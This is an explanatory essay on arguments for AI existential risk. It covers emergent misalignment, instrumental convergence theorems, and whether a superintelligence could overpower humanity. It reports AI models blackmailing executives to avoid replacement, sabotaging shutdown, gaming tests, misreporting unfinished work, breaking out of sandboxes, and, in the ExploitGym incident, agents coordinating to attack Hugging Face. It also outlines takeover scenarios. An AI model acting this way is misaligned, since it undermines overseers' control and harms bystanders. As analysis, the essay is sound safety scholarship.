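The most direct case for optimism is that AI now understands what people mean. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made this case in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). A *language agent* is a program built around a language model that stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. A developer can tell such an agent to win the boat race, and the language model understands that circling in a lagoon doesn't count. Nobody has to turn the goal into a score, and the agent doesn't have to guess it from examples. People can also read the agent's plans.

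They were right about understanding, and today's agents do work from written instructions. But developers now also train these agents heavily on whether they get results, so the instructions are no longer the only source of the agents' goals. Reading the agents' plans also reveals less than it used to. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

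An AI can also understand what people want without being motivated to provide it, as with the robot and the vase. MIRI similarly argues that an AI can answer ethics questions on a test the way its developers would like without having human values. It compares training an AI to training a tiger not to eat people. The tiger learns to connect certain behaviour with certain results, but it doesn't come to share its trainer's wish to live, and it may attack if it gets hungry enough.

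The tiger comparison assumes that an AI has drives of its own underneath its training. A language model is first trained to predict text, which teaches it to write in the voice of almost any character, kind or cruel. Much then depends on which character later training brings out. Researchers have studied this directly, and some of the results surprised them.

### Bad code and bad character

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or power. The researchers then asked the model a set of open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including some that recommended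 enslaving humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

In a control experiment, the users in the examples said they needed the insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the trained model showed almost none of this wider misbehaviour. This suggests that the original model had learned less from the code itself than from what writing it implied about the assistant. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found a pattern of internal activity in models that misbehave this way that corresponds to a "toxic" character. They also restored good behaviour by training a model on a few hundred harmless examples.

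Ordinary reward misspecification can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was rewarded. Once it had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways. When they asked it to work on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

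These experiments are evidence against the idea that a small error in training must lead to a small error in goals. They also make the indifferent machine of the paperclip story look less typical. A model that talks about enslaving humanity resembles a villain from human fiction, and its developers quite easily turned it back into a helpful assistant, a character that also came from human writing.

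### Examples and reasons

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, good behaviour might too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on older Claude models. The researchers measured misbehaviour with *honeypots*, staged situations that give an AI an opportunity to do something wrong. Here, the AI could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on different datasets, whose size they measured in tokens, or pieces of words.

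| Additional training data | Size | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these examples with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

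Thousands of correct examples barely helped until the answers explained why the AI was refusing. The most efficient data showed an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a person with a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting round oversight, rather than an AI facing temptation itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had revised each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. Without that revision, the rate was 19 per cent.

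Training on near-copies of the test improved scores on the honeypots but didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits that covered other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. A developer who looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models about equally safe. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of trials.

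Kutasov and colleagues also studied the difference between knowing values and holding them. They trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. Models that could recall more of the constitution also behaved better, so they had done more than memorise it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and some of this difference remained even in Opus 4.5.

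A similar experiment at OpenAI was less encouraging. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither. They then taught all three mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training. On multiple-choice questions much like the documents, the versions differed as expected. In more realistic conversations, the two trained on the documents scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, all three had similar average scores, and the version trained on documents about bad AIs sometimes behaved better than the one trained on documents about good ones.

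The two results are compatible, because OpenAI used a single collection of fictional scenarios and left out the safety training that Anthropic combined with its documents. Together they show that whether good values carry over depends on details of training that nobody yet understands well. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that in the experience of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team's judgement suggests that the success with ethical advice is not yet typical.

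### How misaligned are current models?

People who work closely with current models disagree about how aligned they are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that he thinks most of them are "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection and what a median human would want after the same reflection, he would probably pick Claude. He is still very worried about future systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that play down problems in their work and write reports that convince reviewers unfinished work is finished. Some of these reports fooled reviewers who had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.

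In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking and given it access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and some similar incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

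The model's willingness to do harm for a narrow task is a mild form of the fault that the extinction argument is about. The model gave other people's interests too little weight compared with the task. It did so in 9 runs but not in the other 34, which suggests that the weight was unreliable or depended on circumstances. These runs don't show that the model cared about nothing but the task.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because an indifferent AI would also behave well if misbehaving didn't help it achieve its goals. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of that summer, argues that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The argument is based on experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to train misaligned ones, and tests of the current ones. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise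 tests more often than Anthropic believes.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was probably low. But they based this judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and METR's conclusions did not change.

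If, as METR reasons, models are safe mainly because they couldn't cause a catastrophe, their record is weak evidence about models that could. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers need the AI's motives to hold in those situations, but can safely test the AI only in others. MIRI compares this to watching a candidate for office play a board game, when the candidate knows they are being watched, to judge whether they would abuse power.

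The evidence so far gives much stronger reason to expect some misalignment than to expect indifference to people. Training regularly produces systems that exaggerate their achievements, cheat on tests or harm bystanders to complete a task. No experiment described here produced a capable system that gave human survival no weight at all, and the villains in the emergent misalignment studies were closer to hostile than indifferent. Thorstad argues that how badly an AI is misaligned matters because it affects whether the AI would seek power over everyone.

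## Would agents with different goals all seek resources and power?

An AI that didn't care about people could still leave them alone if they had nothing it could use and no way to interfere with it. Proponents of instrumental convergence think this would be rare. They argue that a capable agent can usually get more of whatever it ultimately wants by staying in operation, keeping its goal, becoming more capable and controlling more resources.

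### A chess robot and a beach

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrated the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he concluded that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he recalls that some members of lecture audiences stood up and screamed, while his nine-year-old nephew followed the reasoning easily and explained it to friends.

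Self-Aware Systems (2013), Omohundro's website, describes these "drives" as tendencies that a system will act on unless something explicitly counteracts them. They needn't feel like urges. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) compares them to filing a tax return, which people do because it saves them trouble in pursuing almost anything else they want.

One of Bostrom's examples of a final goal is counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An AI with only that goal would not value power or its own existence for their own sake. But the count would take years, and probably nobody else would finish it, so the AI would have a reason to keep itself running. It would also have a reason to protect its goal. If programmers made it want to count seashells instead, it would count less sand, which is a loss by its current goal. Bostrom thinks that for software that can copy itself,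 keeping the goal matters more than survival. The AI loses little when one copy stops, as long as the others still want to count sand.

A more intelligent AI would design better counting machines and make fewer mistakes, so it would have a reason to improve itself. It could also use almost unlimited resources. More energy and computers would let it count faster, and after finishing it could keep rechecking the result or build defences around the beach. Bostrom points out that even an AI that cared only about one small place could use resources from elsewhere. If it could build spacecraft that copied themselves, one successful launch could eventually bring it the resources of many star systems, so the launch might be worthwhile even if those resources helped only a little.

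Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. Intelligence also isn't always worth the resources it uses. The larva of a sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent with strong rivals, or without efficient ways to use raw materials, may do better not to gather more resources. Short tasks can be exceptions too. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Any time it spent gathering resources would delay the delivery.

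### Ranking outcomes at random

Bostrom's thesis concerns a "wide range" of final goals, which leaves open how wide the range is. Suppose we know nothing about what an AI wants. It can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others. If we rank the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the AI's favourite, so there is a three in four chance that the AI has to stay on to get the outcome it wants most. If staying on offers 999 outcomes instead of three, the chance rises to 999 in 1,000, even if the AI doesn't value being on for its own sake.

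These figures depend on how we count. Someone who described the possibilities as "on" and "off" would get one in two. The world also continues after an AI shuts down, and we could divide that future into a thousand outcomes too, according to the weather or how the owners spend the money they save. Staying on has an advantage because the AI can then choose among the later outcomes. Suppose chance picked one of the three later outcomes instead, and we gave each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The AI would compare the value of shutting down with the average of the other three. That average is as likely to be lower as higher, so the AI would stay on only half the time.

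Ranking outcomes at random also needs a justification. It is reasonable if we know nothing about an AI, but the people who train it know something about how it will behave, just as they know something about how a trained network will label photographs of cats and dogs. If an AI had shut down on request in thousands of varied tests, nobody would put the chance that it refuses next time at 999 in 1,000.

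### Taking resources from a region nobody asked it to protect

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) prove a version of the claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They assume that an agent is indifferent to one part of the world, rather than drawing its goals at random, and work out what happens to that part.

Their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources to the regions and acts in each of them. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent values the final state of each region separately, adds up these values, and follows the plan with the highest possible total. Now suppose people live in a region that contributes nothing to the total, whatever happens there. Theorem 2 says that every best plan extracts resources from that region if two conditions hold:

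- The agent can extract them without a permanent cost in other resources.
- They would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them.

In the proof, a plan that leaves the people's region alone can achieve at most some value *u* in the other regions. A plan that takes the resources achieves more than *u* there, and by assumption the agent loses nothing in the people's region. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares slightly about the region. If it could lose at most 3 in that region and the resources add 4 elsewhere, it still takes them.

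Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s and people live in one region. An agent can burn a bit, destroying it to gain one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible outside the people's region. If there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns every bit in the people's region, or all but one, for the energy to turn those 0s into 1s. If the agent also wanted 1s in the people's region, it would still burn or rewrite nearly every 0, so it wouldn't preserve whatever pattern people liked.

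The paper acknowledges that the mathematics isn't difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The model describes an ideal planner that finds the best plan for the whole universe. Because the planner stands outside the world it acts on, the model represents survival and self-improvement only crudely. It also assumes indifference, the most disputed premise of the extinction argument. If the agent is indifferent and profits from taking the resources, the conclusion follows whatever goals it has elsewhere.

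### What "most" goals means

The best-known theorems do concern goals in general. Alexander Turner and colleagues published them in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), and Thorstad gives a simplified account of them. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state *s* is, roughly, how well the agent could do from there on average if we didn't know what it wanted:

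Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect starting from *s* by acting as well as possible. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because power concerns only the future. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. The formula averages over the possible reward functions.

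In the toy case, suppose the agent stays forever in whichever outcome it reaches, and each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutting down then has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single outcome, while staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest reward among three outcomes.

Turner and colleagues prove that if state A offers a copy of all of state B's options, A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. A offers such a copy if, after swapping the labels of some states, every future available to the agent from B is also available from A. They also prove that heading for the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions, under a further condition about which states the agent can reach by other routes. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as one state that leads only to itself, so shutdown offers very few options.

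"Most" here refers to a count of the ways to assign a given set of rewards to the outcomes. Suppose the rewards for the four outcomes in the toy case are 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them. Shutting down gets the highest reward in 6, and one of the other three outcomes gets it in 18. The theorems establish that, for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the state with more options as favour the state with fewer. They don't cover how likely training is to produce any particular arrangement.

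The theorems also define "power" as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which even an agent that wanted to save whales would need. Turner and colleagues suggest that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they call this a conjecture.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. According to Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the results in 2022 from perfect optimisers to a broad class of decision-makers. In 2023 Krakovna and Kramar considered only goals consistent with an agent's training, and argued that an agent that had learned such a goal would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their setup is closer to how developers produce real AI systems, but the argument is still mathematical rather than experimental.

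### When power predicts what an agent will do

Tarsney gives a more general account that doesn't rely on counting outcomes. An agent's options are *lotteries*, sets of possible results with a probability attached to each. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney then considers an agent with unknown goals, and assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order, that no assignment is ruled out, and that the agent cares about something. Such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If that position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

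This supports self-preservation better than the toy case does. A destroyed agent has one lottery left, whatever happens without it. A surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival takes away no options and normally adds some. The argument works however finely we divide the future.

However, most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities. It can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The table shows how well two different agents would do, where 1 is the best possible result.

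| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dreads one outcome and likes the other three equally | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one outcome and doesn't care about the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather be able to rule out the outcomes it dreads than make the ones it wants more likely, and an agent that is hard to please has the opposite preference. Ranking either ability as the greater power would therefore fail to predict one of these choices. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents will choose if we know nothing more about their goals.

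Instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent could gain *near-absolute power*, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That power would help it achieve almost any goal. Suppose total success is worth 1 to an AI, near-absolute power would get it 0.99, and a failed bid for power would get it nothing. If it can expect 0.3 by cooperating with people, a bid is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 30 per cent. If it can expect 0.95 by cooperating, the chance must be above about 96 per cent. An AI that people treat well, or whose goal is nearly satisfied already, therefore has much less reason to try. Tarsney thinks we might learn little from convergence about AIs in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't get anything close to absolute power.

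One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. But if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one person could get their choice only if the others couldn't block it.

### Gallow's random desires

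Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but earning it would take time that Gallow values more. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires.

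Gallow then considers a superintelligence whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires about complete ways the world could go, including which actions it takes. In a single decision between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. With *n* available actions, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one it chooses, which is 25 per cent for three actions.

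Random desires do produce some biases, including one towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action has a certain result, while each of two others could lead to any of four results with equal probability. The values of these nine different results are drawn independently from the same bell curve. A single value varies more than an average of four, so the value of the certain action is more often very high or very low. That action is best about 40 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 30 per cent. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom expected, and towards choices that allow more choices later, as in the toy case.

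Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. Keeping a new and disruptive agent running might even leave more to chance than destroying it. Gallow concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

The best reply is that random desires about complete worlds are hardly what we normally call goals. An agent with such desires is as likely to care about having pressed the left button as about having made any paperclips. Developers train AI to produce results, such as working software or a profitable business, whose value depends little on which actions produced them. Money and computing power help with goals like these far more often than with random desires. But this reply assumes we know something about the AI's goals, so its strength depends on evidence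 about which goals training actually produces. Gallow also calls for more of that evidence.

Clark avoids random goals in another way, by starting from a particular goal. If that goal takes time to achieve and requires the agent to keep working, then switching the agent off makes success less likely, whatever other agents might want. Clark concedes that this shows only that the agent has some incentive to stay on, and that we can't predict what it will do without knowing how strong the incentive is. The incentive can also reverse. An AI that is unsure what it should do might treat people's decision to stop it as evidence that it is making a mistake, and prefer to let them.

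Clark also argues that a good goal removes only part of the danger. An AI that truly wanted people to flourish couldn't achieve this by killing them, but it might still want to make them less likely to overrule it. It could do so by influencing the few people who control it, without harming anyone else, which could lead to disempowerment rather than extinction.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

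- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many of these agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad finds money useful and hopes for a monthly salary, but wouldn't rob a bank to get more. Few people pursue great power at serious cost to others, and most wouldn't want to rule the world even if offered the chance. The extinction argument needs the claim that AI agents would pursue great power even at serious cost to others, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued that power would be useful to them.

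An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to take over the world. Thorstad describes two much stronger kinds of misalignment that could support the third claim. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it cares so much about some other goal that an achievable amount of that goal outweighs the loss. For example, if an AI should count disempowerment as a loss of a trillion points but counts it as a loss of only a thousand, it is underweighting it. Swamping would occur if the AI counted the full trillion but gained a point for every paperclip and could make two trillion of them.

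Thorstad also argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't fill the gap. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an AI can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland offers 999 outcomes and staying active offers three, the method of the toy case implies that an AI with random goals would enter Dreamland 99.7 per cent of the time. A defender of the theorems could accept this, but then designers could avoid the danger simply by adding a Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sensible AI would see all the dreams as much the same. Thorstad finds that plausible, but it means that we can't predict behaviour by counting states.

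Rearranging an agent's values raises a similar difficulty. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but that doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime.

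Defenders of the extinction argument can accept most of this. The bank is safe because Thorstad cares about other people, and these defenders doubt that an AI would care enough. On that view, instrumental convergence only has to explain why an AI without scruples would have a use for power, even if its final goal was as harmless as counting sand. The extinction argument therefore depends heavily on the earlier premise about goals, for which the evidence is mixed.

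Swamping is the more troubling possibility. People's scruples rarely have to compete with a goal that has no upper limit. An AI that respected human interests whenever doing so required little sacrifice might behave well for years, then disregard them when it could gain much more. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

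Thorstad offers some evidence that language models have the necessary scruples. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer shows the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but how a model acts when it meets an obstacle to its goal is better evidence of its scruples than its answer to a hypothetical question.

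### Blackmail, shutdown and sandboxes

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, they gave a model control of a company's email and a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails it read showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used the affair to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

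The researchers then varied the scenario. None of the models they tested resorted to blackmail when they faced neither replacement nor a conflict with their goal. But most were still willing to blackmail when they faced replacement by a model with the same goal. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain that result well, because an AI that wanted only to count the sand on Boracay would have no reason to resist replacement by an equally good counter. The models may have valued their own survival, or imitated characters in stories who fight for their lives.

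For *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When it was also told to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, repeated the test but told the model clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, and the interference stopped. The model had apparently treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its task, much like Omohundro's chess robot.

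Scenarios like these can show that a model will do something in some circumstances, and changing one detail at a time helps to explain why, but they don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues left the models few good ways to protect their goals and put the compromising information directly in front of them. Models may also behave differently when they notice that a situation is artificial. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it wrote that it was a test.

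This makes recent improvements harder to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Some of the improvement might therefore not carry over to real use.

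### An unplanned case

In July 2026 a test at OpenAI led to a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set its agents hacking exercises called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible by mistake. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices over six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board.

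According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on any of the exercises. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said in a September interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents often pursued things because they might be generally useful. For example, they worked hard to get better internet access without a specific plan for how it would help them cheat. Some agents also sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to others, which fits Bostrom's suggestion that software agents may care more about their shared goal than about the survival of any one copy.

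Nobody had told the agents to seek better infrastructure, so the incident supports Thorstad's second claim, that agents will pursue such advantages as well as benefit from them. It doesn't establish the third claim, because being willing to attack another company for a better score is much less extreme than trying to take control from humanity.

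## Could a misaligned superintelligence overpower humanity?

An AI that seeks power over humanity might fail to get it. Success would depend on three abilities that people often treat as one. The first is solving problems, which means finding answers, such as a proof or a flaw in a program. The second is gaining power, which means getting people and machines to do what the AI wants. The third is keeping that power while others fight back.

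People who excel at one of these abilities often lack others. Albert Einstein turned down the presidency of Israel in 1952 because, he wrote, he lacked the aptitude for dealing with people. A superintelligence would not have that weakness, since by definition it would far exceed the best humans at strategy and persuasion as well as physics. To turn these abilities into power, however, it would still need time, access to money and machines, and people who will listen to it. Developers are already providing much of this by connecting AI to the internet and giving it work inside companies.

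Keeping control is harder than seizing it in one respect, because computers need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and people currently supply all of these. An AI that seized control tomorrow would have to keep those people working or quickly find a way to do without them.

### Speed, copies and coordination

As Yudkowsky and Soares argue, an AI could have large advantages without being much cleverer than a person, because it could think faster and copy itself. Thinking faster would not shorten a chemical reaction or a sea voyage. But a physicist takes decades to train, while copying a trained AI takes very little time.

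In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as a day's work for one researcher. Dividing capacity by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold margin of error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI as good as the best human researchers would cost about as much to run as today's models.

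Copies of one model also start with the same knowledge and perhaps the same goals, so they would avoid many of the disagreements that ruin human conspiracies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together even though each had its own sandbox. But copies also share weaknesses, so a method that stops one may stop them all. A developer who catches one misbehaving also learns something about the rest.

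### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems could defeat humanity through numbers alone. He assumed that each system could do anything a person can do from a computer, but no more. He defined "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

Karnofsky used estimates by Ajeya Cotra in which training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He supposed that the first such AI might be trained around 2036. Whoever trained it could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and grow in number to billions. He compared them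 to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the newer estimate by Chan and colleagues, which starts from a real company's hardware, is not wildly different. The supposition also requires an AI that can do all the work a person can do remotely, which doesn't exist yet.

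Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers might not stop misaligned AI systems, because they could behave well until they had a good chance of winning, as rebels often do, and could meanwhile find human allies and computers that nobody else controlled. Others expect AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments to keep one another in check, but he argues that this wouldn't help if the systems sided with each other against people.

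That answer assumes, as he says at the start, that AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. If most of them were loyal, people would instead have hundreds of millions of tireless AI guards. Having so many AI systems therefore makes widespread misalignment much more dangerous, but it does little to help a single rogue system if the others are loyal.

### AI improving AI

Good's "intelligence explosion" would add a further advantage, because AI could improve the very thing that makes it powerful. Chan and colleagues model what might happen once AI does all AI research. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, roughly how much an AI can do with a fixed amount of computing power. Better software lets the same computers do the work of more researchers, who improve the software again:

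growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Here *c* is a constant, *λ* measures how much additional researchers speed up discovery, and *β* measures how quickly discoveries become harder to make. If *λ* is larger than *β*, progress accelerates. If *λ* is smaller, progress slows even though the number of automated researchers keeps growing.

Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. The table compares this case with two less favourable ones. In each, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace.

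| Case | First doubling | Second | Third | Ninth | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *λ* = 1.40, *β* = 1.01 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| *λ* = *β* | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| *λ* = 0.80, *β* = 1.00 | 4.5 months | 5.2 months | 5.9 months | 13.6 months | 75 months |

Nine doublings would make the software 512 times better. In the first case, progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today. The historical data can't rule out the slowest case, which falls within the range of uncertainty in two of the three research areas. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from better hardware.

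The model also leaves out the time it takes to build each new AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can't run away towards infinity unless that time shrinks towards zero. Training runs can now take three months or more. If nobody could shorten them, there would be at most eight generations in two years, however fast each one ran. Growth could still be extremely rapid, because each generation might be a bigger improvement than the last.

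### The case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect growth in intelligence to slow.

Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. Any step that can't be sped up also limits the whole process. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time became instantaneous, the process would be only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar point about AI research: doing automated tasks more efficiently eventually stops helping much if other tasks still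 need people. Energy, materials and physics also limit hardware improvements.

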